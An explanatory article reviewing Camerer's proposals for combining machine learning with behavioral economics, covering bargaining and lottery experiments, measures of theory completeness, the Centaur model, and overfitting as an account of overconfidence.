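# Artificial intelligence and behavioral economics: modeling and predicting human choice

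## What did Camerer propose, and what did the first examples show?

Behavioral economics studies how people actually choose, including how they depart from the consistent, self-interested person of textbook theory. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives a rule for prediction from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Both fields try to predict behavior. In *Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics* (2019), Colin Camerer, a behavioral economist at the California Institute of Technology, described how each field might contribute to the other.

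The chapter began as a paper for the first conference on the economics of AI held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization, in Toronto in September 2017. The conference papers were published in *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a volume meant to set a research agenda for economists. Camerer (2017), in the conference draft of *Artificial intelligence and behavioral economics*, offered "2-1/2 highly speculative ideas". The published chapter had three, all still described as "highly speculative". The volume also includes an edited version of the response given at the conference by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose work with Amos Tversky did much to found behavioral economics.

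Camerer's first idea is that machine learning can find variables that affect choice but are missing from existing theories. The second is that some common errors people make when predicting resemble the errors of badly done machine learning. The third is that the AI firms use, such as recommender systems, can either make up for human limits or exploit them, and that economists should study both. The first idea is the easiest to test, and researchers had already run experiments on it when Camerer wrote.

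### Features, overfitting and the LASSO

A feature is a measured variable that a model uses to make a prediction. In predicting what someone will pay for a lottery ticket, the prize and the chance of winning are features, and the buyer's age could be another. The analyst gives the program many cases with known features and outcomes, and the program searches for the rule with the smallest average error.

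A flexible program can fit its data too closely. Suppose an analyst has a hundred shoppers and two hundred facts about each. Some weighted sum of those facts will almost certainly reproduce all hundred purchases exactly, even if none of the facts has anything to do with shopping. That rule has fitted accidents in the data, a problem called overfitting, and it will do badly on the next hundred shoppers. Analysts usually guard against this by fitting the model on one part of the data, the training set, and measuring its accuracy on another, the test set. Liang (2025) describes this method for economists in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. In a common variant, cross-validation, the analyst cuts the data into several parts and uses each part as the test set once.

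Splitting the data detects overfitting, while regularization reduces it by putting a penalty on complexity. The best-known example is the LASSO, a form of regression. Ordinary regression picks the weights b₁, b₂, … on the features that make the squared prediction error as small as possible. The LASSO minimizes a sum of two terms:

squared prediction error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

Every nonzero weight now adds a penalty, so a feature that reduces the error by less than the penalty it would add gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out of the model. The number λ sets how severe the penalty is, and analysts usually choose it by cross-validation. Ridge regression, a close relative, penalizes the squares of the weights, which shrinks the weights of weak features without removing them.

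### A theory as a bet on a few features

Camerer first gives the conventional definition of behavioral economics as the study of natural limits on computation, willpower and self-interest. He then proposes defining it more loosely, as open-mindedness about which variables influence economic choices. In the simplest textbook theory, those variables are only prices, information and constraints such as a budget. Behavioral economists have added others, including limited attention, concern for other people's payoffs, and the influence of the other options available. Most of these additions came from neighboring sciences, especially psychology.

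Camerer would look for predictors beyond the neighboring social sciences. A feature can be anything that helps predict a choice, including hand movements while choosing, where the eyes rest, mood, wealth or genes. The analyst measures as much as possible and leaves the selection of features to the algorithm.

On this view, a theory is a claim that a small number of features will predict well. An economist who explains demand by price alone assumes that everything else matters much less. Comparing the theory with a model that uses a very long list of features tests this claim. If the model predicts new data no better than the theory, the theory's few features were enough. If it predicts better, the gap indicates how much predictable behavior the theory has left unexplained, and the features responsible can be used to build a better theory.

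One drawback of this open-mindedness is that a feature can predict a choice without causing it, and Camerer notes that policymakers will care most about variables that someone can control. Liang adds that a model that predicts imperfectly across many settings can be more useful than one that is very accurate in a single setting, because lessons from one setting can be applied in another. A long feature list is therefore better for checking theories than for replacing them, and the early experimenters mostly used it that way.

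### Bargaining against the clock

Camerer's main example is an experiment on bargaining. From the 1980s on, most laboratory bargaining experiments fixed who could make which offer and when, because game theory gave precise predictions for such rules. Real bargaining is much freer. In *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019) let people bargain as they liked, apart from a deadline and a set way to close a deal.

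Two players divided a sum of $1 to $6, in whole dollars, with each amount equally likely. Only the informed player knew the sum, and the uninformed player knew that the other knew it. They bargained over the uninformed player's share by moving cursors along a scale from $0 to $6. They had two seconds to choose an opening position and then ten seconds to bargain. If the cursors met and stayed together for a second and a half, the players had a deal. If time ran out, both got nothing. In eight sessions at two Californian universities, 110 people played 120 rounds each, with a new random partner every round.

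Even this free-form game has a theory. The informed player always has a reason to plead that the sum is small. If such pleas led to agreement as reliably as admissions that the sum is large, everyone would plead poverty and nobody would believe it. Disagreement is what keeps the plea credible. To make this exact, let S be a small sum and L a large one, let g be the probability of a deal at each sum, and let x be what the uninformed player can expect to receive. An informed player who behaves truthfully expects g × (sum) − x. Truthful behavior has to pay at both sums:

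g(S)·S − x(S) ≥ g(L)·S − x(L)

g(L)·L − x(L) ≥ g(S)·L − x(S)

Adding the two lines and cancelling the x terms leaves (g(L) − g(S)) × (L − S) ≥ 0. Since L is larger than S, deals must be at least as frequent at the large sum. This result holds however the players move their cursors, because it depends only on what each player knows.

To get precise rates, Camerer and colleagues also assumed that people are drawn to equal splits, and they worked out two versions. In the efficient version, the uninformed player's share stops growing at $2, and no deal fails once the sum reaches $4. In the equal-split version, the players halve every sum, which leads to some disagreement at every sum below $6.

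| Sum to divide | Deal rate, efficient version | Deal rate, equal-split version | Observed deal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| $2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| $3 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| $4 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| $5 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| $6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

As the theory predicted, deals became more frequent as the sum grew. This is a real success, given that the theory uses no information about what the players do. But statistical tests rejected the exact rates that both versions of the theory predicted. At $6, both versions predict that every game ends in a deal, yet about one in five ended with nothing for either side.

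Camerer and colleagues then tested whether cursor movements could explain some of the rest. The software had logged both players' cursor positions every 25 milliseconds. From these records they built 34 features, such as the current gap between the cursors, the time since anyone last moved, and which player moved first. They fitted a LASSO model on seven of the eight sessions, predicted the outcomes of the remaining one, and repeated this until every session had served as the test set. They did this separately for each of the first eight seconds of play, using only games still in progress.

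They judged the predictions with a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which they explain with a smoke alarm. Making the alarm less sensitive stops it from going off for burnt toast, but it may then miss a fire. Similarly, a model that predicts disagreement flags a negotiation when the predicted risk reaches a threshold, which can be set higher or lower. For each threshold, the curve plots the share of real disagreements that the model catches against the share of successful deals that it wrongly flags. (Camerer's chapter mistakenly describes these two rates as shares of the flagged cases.) Random guessing gives a diagonal line, and a better model bends the curve toward the upper left. The area under the curve summarizes this in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

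From about the third second on, the cursor features alone predicted disagreement about as well as the sum alone. A model with both did better than the sum alone at every second, and the reduction in error was statistically significant from three seconds onward. None of the models was especially accurate, since even the best areas were about 0.75. But in equilibrium the cursor features should add nothing once the sum is known, so any reliable improvement is evidence of something the theory leaves out. The cursor features were also a fair substitute for the sum, which a mediator or outside analyst usually cannot see.

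In the model, a wide gap between the cursors late in the game predicts failure, which is close to a tautology. Other patterns are less obvious. Even near the deadline, opening offers helped predict the outcome after accounting for the cursors' current positions, and a generous current offer was more strongly associated with a deal when the opening offer had been low. Failure was also more likely when each player had settled on a different "natural" amount, such as half of $4 against half of $6. Camerer and colleagues warn that none of these patterns establishes causes. A player who keeps moving the cursor may be making a deal more likely, or may have been going to agree anyway. Camerer, Chen and colleagues (2022) later replicated the earlier findings in *Using Machine Learning to Understand Bargaining Experiments*.

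### Putting a price on a gamble

Camerer's second example concerns gambles with known odds, for which economists have two standard theories. Unlike in the first example, machine learning found almost nothing that theory had missed.

In expected utility theory, a person assigns each prize a utility, which is a number for how much the prize is worth to them. They multiply each utility by the prize's probability and add up the results. A cautious person's utility grows more slowly than the amount of money. If utility is the square root of the dollar amount, a 50% chance of $100 has a utility of half of 10, or 5, which is also the utility of a certain $25. That person would sell the gamble for anything above $25, although it pays $50 on average.

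Kahneman and Tversky developed prospect theory to explain choices that break this rule. Many people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000. But when offered a 25 percent chance of $3,000 or a 20 percent chance of $4,000, many choose the larger prize. No set of utilities can produce both answers, because the second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, which cannot change which option has the higher expected utility. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they distort probabilities. This distortion makes the drop from certainty to 80 percent feel larger than the drop from 25 to 20 percent.

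In *Using methods from machine learning to evaluate behavioral models of choice*, Peysakhovich and Naecker (2017) compared theories of this kind with machine learning. In the part with known odds, as Camerer describes it, 315 workers on the online marketplace Mechanical Turk stated what they would pay for each of ten gambles. Each gamble could pay one of two randomly generated prizes or nothing. The machine-learning models, a LASSO and a ridge regression, had 175 variables. Peysakhovich and Naecker fitted both the theories and the machine-learning models on 70 percent of the answers and tested them on the other 30 percent.

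The competing prospect theory model had two parameters, one for the curvature of utility and one for the distortion of probabilities. Its error on the test set almost exactly matched that of the two machine-learning models. Fitting separate parameters for each person cut the error by about half, and prospect theory and ridge regression again performed about equally well. Differences between people evidently mattered far more than the choice between prospect theory and machine learning. Peysakhovich and Naecker also examined the fitted machine-learning models and found that they had in effect learned expected utility with distorted probabilities.

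This result is good for the theory, but it is narrower than "175 variables against two" suggests, because all 175 come from the two prizes and the three probabilities. Those five numbers and their squares make ten terms, and the products of those terms in pairs and threes supply the other 165. None of the variables describes the person, the screen or the mood of the day. The bargaining study tested whether new measurements help, whereas this one tested whether a more flexible formula helps when the measurements stay the same, so it leaves Camerer's hope for new behavioral variables untested. The two-parameter model also covers only how prospect theory treats probabilities, not how it treats losses. The training data was 70 percent of 3,150 answers, or about 2,200, which is not much for a flexible model to learn from, and Liang cautions that ties of this kind do not rule out machine learning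 doing better with more data.

Camerer's chapter does not describe the other half of the study, which looked at choices under ambiguity, where the probabilities are unknown. In all, Peysakhovich and Naecker collected about 6,000 choices from over 600 people. People often avoid ambiguous bets. Given an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with an unknown mixture, many would rather bet on the first urn, whichever color wins. No single belief about the second urn can explain this, since a person who thinks red is unlikely there should be glad to bet on black. The pattern is called ambiguity aversion and goes back to work by Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, according to the TIAA Institute's *Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2019).

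Peysakhovich and Naecker also tested two of the most widely studied models of choice when the odds are hidden. One is a linear version of maximin preferences, in which people give weight to the worst of the probabilities they consider possible. The other is second-order expected utility, in which people hold beliefs about the probabilities themselves and dislike being unsure of them. Neither could compete with the machine-learning models on new data. Peysakhovich and Naecker concluded that theorists could gain from a new model of ambiguity aversion that carries over between settings. This result arguably supports Camerer's first idea better than the half of the findings included in the chapter, because the same method that found no gap between theory and machine learning under known odds found one when the odds were hidden.

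### Kahneman's reply

In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, Kahneman (2019) agreed that a learning algorithm with a mass of data will find much more than a theory was designed to explain, and hoped that some of the variables it finds would become hypotheses. His reason was a complaint that psychologists treat a theory as confirmed when its predictions are statistically significant, even if it explains very little of the variation in behavior, and write off the rest as noise. Machine learning is good at examining this unexplained variation.

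Kahneman was not sure that new signals would always be interesting, and the bargaining data support his doubt. Cursors that are far apart precede a failed deal, but this signal adds nothing useful to theory. The lingering effect of a low opening offer is closer to the kind of interesting signal Kahneman had in mind, since it fits an existing idea about reference points and could be tested in a controlled experiment. Ranking features by predictive power does not separate these two kinds of signal, so researchers have to do that themselves.

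Kahneman's complaint also applies to the machine used to evaluate a theory. When the machine predicts new data better than the theory does, the theory has missed at least the difference. When the two tie, either the theory has captured nearly everything the features can reveal, or the machine was too weak or had too little data to find the rest. Peysakhovich and Naecker proposed treating the machine's accuracy as an upper bound on what any theory could explain, but this holds only if the machine has learned all there is to learn. Camerer and colleagues described the accuracy of their own cursor model as a lower bound, because they expected richer recordings to predict better. Measuring how much a theory misses requires knowing the smallest possible error, and neither study had a direct way to find it.

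## How close do theories of choice come to the best possible prediction?

Even a perfect theory of behavior makes errors. Two people offered the same lottery will often name different prices, and a rule that uses only the prizes and the odds has to predict one price for both. The error that remains for the best possible rule using the measured features is called the irreducible error. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, proposed grading a theory by how far it gets from a naive guess toward that limit:

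completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

A theory that does no better than the naive guess scores 0, and one that leaves only the irreducible error scores 1.

### A lookup table for lotteries

Irreducible error is easy to estimate when many people have answered the same questions. Fudenberg and colleagues used data from 179 students in Zurich who all priced the same 50 lotteries, each with two possible outcomes. The price was the smallest sure payment the student would prefer to the lottery. The researchers used the training set to make a lookup table of the average price for each lottery. The table contains no theory, but with about 179 answers per lottery, no rule based only on prizes and odds can predict new answers noticeably better, because the average is the single prediction with the smallest squared error.

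| Prediction | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the lottery (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| Lookup table (irreducible error) | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes 35.38 of the 38.23 points of error that any rule using the same features could remove. Its error is only a third lower than the naive error, but the lookup table does hardly any better, so a better formula for those features could improve predictions very little. Better predictions would need new features, such as the person's response times or answers to other lotteries. Those features would also lower the irreducible error, and prospect theory might then look much less complete.

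Other theories have more room to improve. A leading model of how people misperceive randomness was only 14 percent complete when Fudenberg and colleagues tested it on sequences people made up to imitate a random process.

Outside the laboratory, exactly the same case rarely recurs, so a lookup table seldom works. Researchers then use a machine-learning model to approximate the best possible rule. Because the model may predict less accurately than that rule, the resulting figure is an upper bound on the theory's completeness.

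### Good theory or flexible formula?

A score of 92 percent could mean that prospect theory describes people accurately, or that its formula is flexible enough to fit almost any behavior. To distinguish these possibilities, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?* (2026), fitted theories to randomly generated behavior. For the 25 Zurich lotteries that involve only gains, they had a computer draw 1,000 random sets of prices, requiring that each price lie between the lottery's two prizes and that a plainly better lottery get a higher price. They then fitted each theory to each set as closely as its parameters allowed.

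restrictiveness = average error of the theory's best fit / average error of the naive rule

A score of 0 means the theory can fit any data, and a score of 1 means it fits random data no better than the naive rule does. A good theory should fit real behavior well and random behavior badly.

A three-parameter version of prospect theory was 95 percent complete on the real prices, but its restrictiveness was only 0.28. It would also have fitted most other sensible-looking behavior, so its success on two-outcome lotteries is weak evidence that it is right. A rival theory, in which people are averse to disappointing outcomes, was more restrictive, at 0.47, but only 27 percent complete.

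One parameter of prospect theory sets how strongly the probability distortion curves. A version of the theory with only this parameter was both more complete and more restrictive than the two-parameter disappointment theory. Another parameter, which raises or lowers the whole distortion curve, mostly added flexibility. The evidence is therefore stronger for the core idea, that people distort probabilities, than for the full formula.

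Prospect theory also rules out more patterns of choice when lotteries are more complicated. Its restrictiveness was 0.57 on a set of three-outcome lotteries and 0.83 on a set of six-outcome lotteries. The Peysakhovich and Naecker study used three-outcome gambles and a version of the theory with fewer parameters, so the theory's tie with machine learning there is probably harder to attribute to flexibility alone.

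### How many steps ahead do players think?

In a game, the best choice depends on what the other player does. The standard prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to the other's. People playing a game for the first time often choose something else. Cognitive hierarchy theory, which Camerer developed with Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong, explains this by assuming that players reason to different depths and think others reason less deeply than they do. A level-0 player chooses at random. A level-1 player makes the best reply to a random opponent. Players at each higher level make the best reply to a mixture of all the levels below. One parameter sets how common each level is.

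Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues give an example with three actions. The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same table.

| Own action | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| C | 30 | 100 | 60 |

Against a random opponent, A yields 40 on average, B yields 33 and C yields 63, so a level-1 player chooses C. The best reply to C is A, which yields 70. But a level-2 player expects a mix of random and level-1 opponents, and chooses A only when expecting more than 70 percent of them to be level 1. In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose A and get 40 each. They would get 80 each if both chose B, but B is not the best reply at any level.

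Camerer reported a test of the theory on 200 games of this size with random payoffs. Guessing at random mispredicts two-thirds of choices, and the best possible rule still mispredicts 29 percent, because people facing the same game choose differently. The cognitive hierarchy was 92 percent complete, against 51 percent for Nash equilibrium and 97 percent for a machine-learning rule based on structural features of the games. (The printed table has the scores of its two benchmarks the wrong way round, giving 1 to random guessing and 0 to the best possible rule.)

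Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues later used a pool of 486 games that included these 200, and looked at three overlapping groups within it:

| Group of games | Games | Completeness of the cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| No action is worse than another whatever the opponent does | 359 | 68% |
| Cooperation would pay far more in total than the choices of level-1 and higher players | 161 | 68% |
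| The level-1 action is clearly the best reply to a random opponent | 175 | 97% |

The pool also contains 200 games that researchers had designed to make level-1 predictions fail, so some drop from 92 percent is unsurprising. Still, the spread shows that completeness depends on the set of cases as well as the theory. A theorist who tests only games where the level-1 choice is obvious will conclude that there is nothing left to explain.

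All these scores are for predicting which action a player will take. The theory did worse at predicting what share of people would choose each action. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang found it only 44 percent complete on that task, compared with 73 percent for a simpler model. The simpler model assumes that everyone reasons one step but makes mistakes, so people choose actions with higher payoffs more often but don't always choose the best one. Adding the higher levels of reasoning back improved it by only 0.2 percentage points. Both models had a restrictiveness of at least 0.97, so flexibility does not explain how well they fit. Much first-time play seems to come from error-prone, one-step reasoning.

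### Turning a gap into a theory

A low score shows that a theory is missing something, but not what. Liang reviews several attempts to identify the missing piece, including an influential 2019 study with Drew Fudenberg. They trained an algorithm that predicted play in games better than the leading theories did, then picked out the games that the algorithm got right and the level-1 model got wrong. In these games, people had responded to the payoffs as if they were risk averse, avoiding actions with a high average payoff but a bad worst case. The level-1 model did not account for this behavior, but it was easy to add. The extended model matched the algorithm on the existing data and also predicted well in new games.

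Researchers have since done the same with a repeated game, where an established learning model was only about 30 percent complete. The features that mattered most to the algorithm suggested that players sorted their actions into two classes and avoided choosing from the same class again and again. Once that habit was added, the learning model predicted as well as the algorithm.

Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) automated an earlier step, the search for cases that a theory cannot explain. Their program proposes small sets of choices and fits the theory to them using whatever utilities work best. It then adjusts the choices step by step to find changes that alter people's behavior a lot but the theory's predictions very little. Applied to expected utility theory, the program rediscovered the Allais paradox and the pattern in which people prefer a sure $3,000 to a larger but uncertain prize,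 then switch to the larger prize when the chances of winning both shrink. It also found violations that nobody had documented, and people in a follow-up experiment violated the theory in those cases.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) came closest to what Camerer had in mind, because they found new variables. Their algorithm predicted from mugshots whether judges would jail defendants before trial. To learn which features the algorithm was using, they generated pairs of faces that differed mainly in the predicted risk of detention and asked people to describe the difference. From the answers, they learned that "well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" defendants were more likely to go free. As in the games, people had to name the pattern the algorithm had found.

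### What larger datasets changed

Where theory and machine learning predicted equally well on a few thousand answers, machine learning might still have done better with more data. *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (Bourgin and colleagues, 2019) made it possible to answer this question for risky choice by introducing a dataset of over 13,000 choice problems, far more than any before it. Peterson and colleagues (2021) used the dataset to train a series of neural networks. Some had to follow the structure of expected utility or prospect theory but could learn any curve for utility or probability. Prospect theory with learned curves predicted choices better than the usual formulas. The most accurate network had no theoretical structure and could let the value of one gamble depend on the other gamble on offer.

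That network's advantage was partly specific to its data. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) trained networks on the big online dataset and on a smaller one from university laboratories. Each network predicted the kind of data it was trained on much better than the other kind. The laboratory network's error was about five times as large on the online choices as on new laboratory choices. Online participants chose closer to fifty-fifty even when one gamble was plainly better, which suggested that many were guessing or careless. Adding this kind of random noise in decisions to the laboratory network accounted for more than half of the discrepancy.

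Another line of work uses theories of choice as inputs to machine-learning models. One such theory, BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), departs from both expected utility and prospect theory. As *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026) describes it, each simulated person values a gamble by adding an estimate of its expected value, the average of a few outcomes imagined in one of four ways, and random noise. The four ways correspond to tendencies such as avoiding regret or guarding against the worst outcome.

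*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest to predict choices in 60 new problems after training on 210. The winner was a machine-learning model whose features included BEAST's predictions. A purely behavioral model based on BEAST came second and was not significantly worse. The only entry that used no behavioral theory came 16th out of 20. One would have to average the choices of about 24 people to predict the next person's choice better than the winner did, compared with 15 people for the entry without theory. On problems with known odds and no feedback, the figure was 15 for BEAST alone and only 7 for the best version of prospect theory, even though prospect theory is 92 percent complete at pricing simple lotteries.

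Theory had an obvious advantage when there were so few problems to learn from. In the finished study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* under the same title, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) found that this advantage persists with far more data. On two large datasets, their hybrid, BEAST-GB, predicted better than neural networks trained on extensive data and better than dozens of behavioral models. It also held up in new experimental contexts. BEAST uses no information beyond the gambles themselves, so a large enough network could in principle learn everything it contributes, but in practice the theory still points to patterns that the network would otherwise miss.

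Theory also helps when a model is applied in a new setting. Andrews and colleagues (2024), whose work Liang reviews, fitted models in one setting and tested them in another. For risky choice, black-box algorithms predicted better than economic models within a setting but worse across settings. The economic models had the advantage specifically when the new setting involved different lotteries. A restrictive theory should have this advantage because it cannot fit the quirks of one dataset and carry them over to the next.

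### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt at general prediction starts from a language model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. They then fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1, meaning they took the already trained model and trained it further on this text. Given an experiment's instructions and a participant's earlier choices, the resulting model, Centaur, predicts the next choice.

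Binz and colleagues scored models by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns more probability to the choices people actually made. On participants held out of training, Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialized cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without Centaur's extra training. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64 percent for the actual choice, and 0.56 to 57 percent. Centaur scored better than the specialized models in all but one experiment.

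Some of Centaur's lead may come from how the comparison was set up. Each specialized model used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur can pick up a person's habits from the earlier choices in its input. This could be a large advantage, since differences between people mattered a lot in the Peysakhovich and Naecker study. But it is less likely to explain how well Centaur did on unfamiliar experiments. In a task with three options to explore, Centaur scored 0.42 (lower is better), while a specialized model fitted to the most similar experiment in the training data scored 0.98. Black-box models can evidently predict well in new settings if they have learned from enough different ones.

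Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise the dataset but object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. In their view, a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, and Centaur proposes none. They add that a real theory excludes some behavior. No serious theory of memory, for example, allows memories of events to become more available as time passes, but Centaur could learn to predict such data as easily as real data. This objection about restrictiveness is strong, because a model that could have fitted any data explains little by fitting human data.

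Binz and colleagues say the next step is to turn Centaur into a finished theory. They also used it to improve a small theory. In an earlier experiment, people had chosen between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. It suggested that people count the positive ratings and let the most reliable expert break ties. This rule fitted the choices better than the strategies in the original study did, but much worse than Centaur. In the choices that only Centaur predicted, Binz and colleagues saw that people followed a more reliable expert even when the other product had more positive ratings. They therefore replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new rule fitted as well as Centaur and was still readable.

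Fudenberg and Liang had used their algorithm in the same way, but this experiment had fewer than 100 participants, too few to train a good algorithm from scratch. Orr and colleagues' objection is much weaker against this use, because the explanation is in the final rule and Centaur only helps to find it.

### Language models in place of people

A language model that can predict participants' choices might also replace them, which would make experiments cheaper and allow some that would be unethical with people. The early tests Liang reviews were encouraging about average behavior. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing, language models made and accepted offers much as people do. Like people, they also became more generous when told that a third party would see their choices, and were more likely to pick an option presented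 as the status quo. But they were more cooperative and altruistic than the median person, their answers varied far less than people's, and they were too knowledgeable to imitate a crowd guessing at general-knowledge questions. Liang's deeper worry is that nothing guarantees a language model's predictions in new settings will be consistent with those in old ones, whereas an economic theory's logic ties the two together. A simulated shopper could pick the same product as a real one and still respond differently when the price changes. This matters because the experiments worth simulating are the new ones, which have no human data to check the answers against.

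## Is human judgment like badly done machine learning?

Doctors, managers and admissions officers forecast outcomes from features, as machine learning programs do. Camerer's second suggestion is that some of the typical errors people make in these forecasts are those of a badly run learning program. It grew out of a long line of research comparing experts with simple formulas.

### Experts against formulas

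The research began in 1954 with a short book by Paul Meehl, a practicing clinician with an unusual interest in statistics. He gathered every study he could find that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a simple statistical model. Camerer counts 22 such studies and reports that the model tied or beat the average clinician in all of them. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) count 20 in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*.

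Clinicians were often good at measuring a variable, or at knowing that it mattered, but worse at combining variables with sensible weights and at using the same weights every time. Meehl later compared combining variables by judgment to guessing a supermarket bill by looking at the heap of groceries, when the clerk can add it up.

Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later combined the results of studies on human health and behavior and found that formulas were about 10 percent more accurate than human judgment on average. Formulas were substantially better in only 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis. They also need data. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, explained that people still did most forecasting of world events because the data are hard to quantify and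 it is unclear which past cases are comparable.

Camerer's favorite example is a study by the psychologist Robyn Dawes of admissions to a PhD program at the University of Oregon. Dawes took each applicant's score on a standard admissions test, undergraduate grades and the quality of their undergraduate college, put them on a common scale and added them up. Among 111 students who had enrolled and stayed, this sum had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of their success, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings.

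The comparison is rougher than it looks. The committee had presumably turned away the applicants it rated lowest, so its ratings of the remaining students probably lay close together, which lowers their correlation with anything else. But some of the faculty who judged the students' success had probably also rated them as applicants, which would make the committee's ratings look more accurate.

### Why a model of a judge can beat the judge

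Dawes also built a formula to predict the committee's ratings, without using any information about how students turned out. The formula predicted later success slightly better than the committee did, with a correlation of 0.25.

An equation that Kaufmann and Wittmann use explains how this can happen. It splits a judge's accuracy, r, into parts:

r = G × E × S + C × √(1 − E²) × √(1 − S²)

E is the correlation between the outcome and the best weighted sum of the features. S is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best imitates them, so it measures how consistently the judge follows a formula. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and it is high when the judge's weights are good. C is the correlation between the two sums' errors, and it is positive when the judge notices something useful that the sums miss.

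The imitation follows its formula perfectly, so its accuracy is G × E. If G is 0.8 and E is 0.5, the imitation scores 0.40. A judge with a consistency of 0.75 and no extra insight (C = 0) scores 0.30. The judge would need a C of about 0.17 to match the imitation. The imitation is more accurate whenever the judge's departures from the formula reduce accuracy overall.

Models that imitate human judges usually outperform them, but not by much. Kaufmann and Wittmann list results for 39 tasks in medicine, business, education and psychology. The model beat the judges in 28 of them, but by less than 0.1 in 22 of those 28. The judges did better in ten, including tasks where clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from inkblot tests. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the model's advantage depended on whether the judges were experts or novices.

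### The overfitting hypothesis

Camerer could never persuade an admissions committee at either of two universities to compute statistical ratings, even to weed out hopeless applications. He thinks this is because people hate to throw information away. A LASSO model drops weak features, but few professors can ignore a letter of recommendation in front of them. Hiring committees likewise hold short, unstructured interviews, although these predict nothing about later performance that numbers don't predict better.

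From this Camerer draws a hypothesis about overconfidence. People keep too many features, which is overfitting, and they do not expect their accuracy to drop on new cases. A small regression shows what should happen to such a person. Suppose someone learns from 20 past cases. The outcome is a weighted sum of some features plus a random part with a variance of 1, so even the true rule has an expected squared error of 1. The learner fits p weights by ordinary regression, including all the features that matter and perhaps some that don't. On average, each weight lets the rule absorb one-twentieth of the random part. In the training data this looks like accuracy. For fresh outcomes with the same features, whatever the rule absorbed is a mistake, which adds to the new random part:

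expected error on the training data = 1 − p/20

expected error on fresh outcomes = 1 + p/20

| Weights fitted | Error on the training data | Error on fresh outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A learner who uses training error to judge how accurate their future predictions will be becomes more confident with each useless feature they add, even as those predictions get worse.

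Camerer sees the same widening gap in a 1965 experiment by Stuart Oskamp. Eight clinical psychologists and 24 students read about a real person in four stages, starting with three sentences and ending with about five pages. After each stage they answered the same 25 multiple-choice questions about the person's attitudes and behavior. Guessing would have gotten 20 percent right. Accuracy was 26 percent after the first stage and 28 percent after the last, not a statistically significant difference, while confidence rose from 33 to 53 percent. The psychologists did no better than the students.

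The rise in confidence fits the hypothesis, but the accuracy figures don't fit it well, because overfitting should have made the answers worse and they stayed about the same. Perhaps the later pages contained some useful facts that offset the harm. A decline would also be hard to detect in people who start only six points above chance. But the results are equally consistent with the simpler explanation that people feel better informed when they have read more, whether or not they have learned anything useful.

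The training set is also a problem. The learner in the regression has 20 cases with known outcomes, while Oskamp's readers had one person and whatever they remembered of others. If past experience was their training set, the psychologists among them had a larger one, which should both improve accuracy and narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy. Camerer cites an earlier study of clinicians in which experience reduced overconfidence but barely improved accuracy, so the regression matches only the first of these findings.

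It is even unclear which kind of overconfidence is involved. Camerer defines overconfidence as putting too narrow a range around a prediction. Moore and Healy call this overprecision and distinguish it from other kinds, such as overrating oneself relative to others. Oskamp measured how likely people thought their answers were to be right, which is related but not the same.

Camerer proposed testing the hypothesis by collecting human predictions, training a good model on the same task, and then deliberately training a bad one, for example by leaving out the correction for overfitting. If the hypothesis is right, the bad model should make the errors that people make. Studies that only compare people with good models cannot show whether it is right. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, for example, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found that algorithms predicted reoffending better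 than people did when both had a richer set of risk factors. The algorithms' lead could arise because people overfit the extra factors or because they ignored them. It was especially large when people did not get immediate feedback on each prediction, which suggests that people can learn something from their errors.

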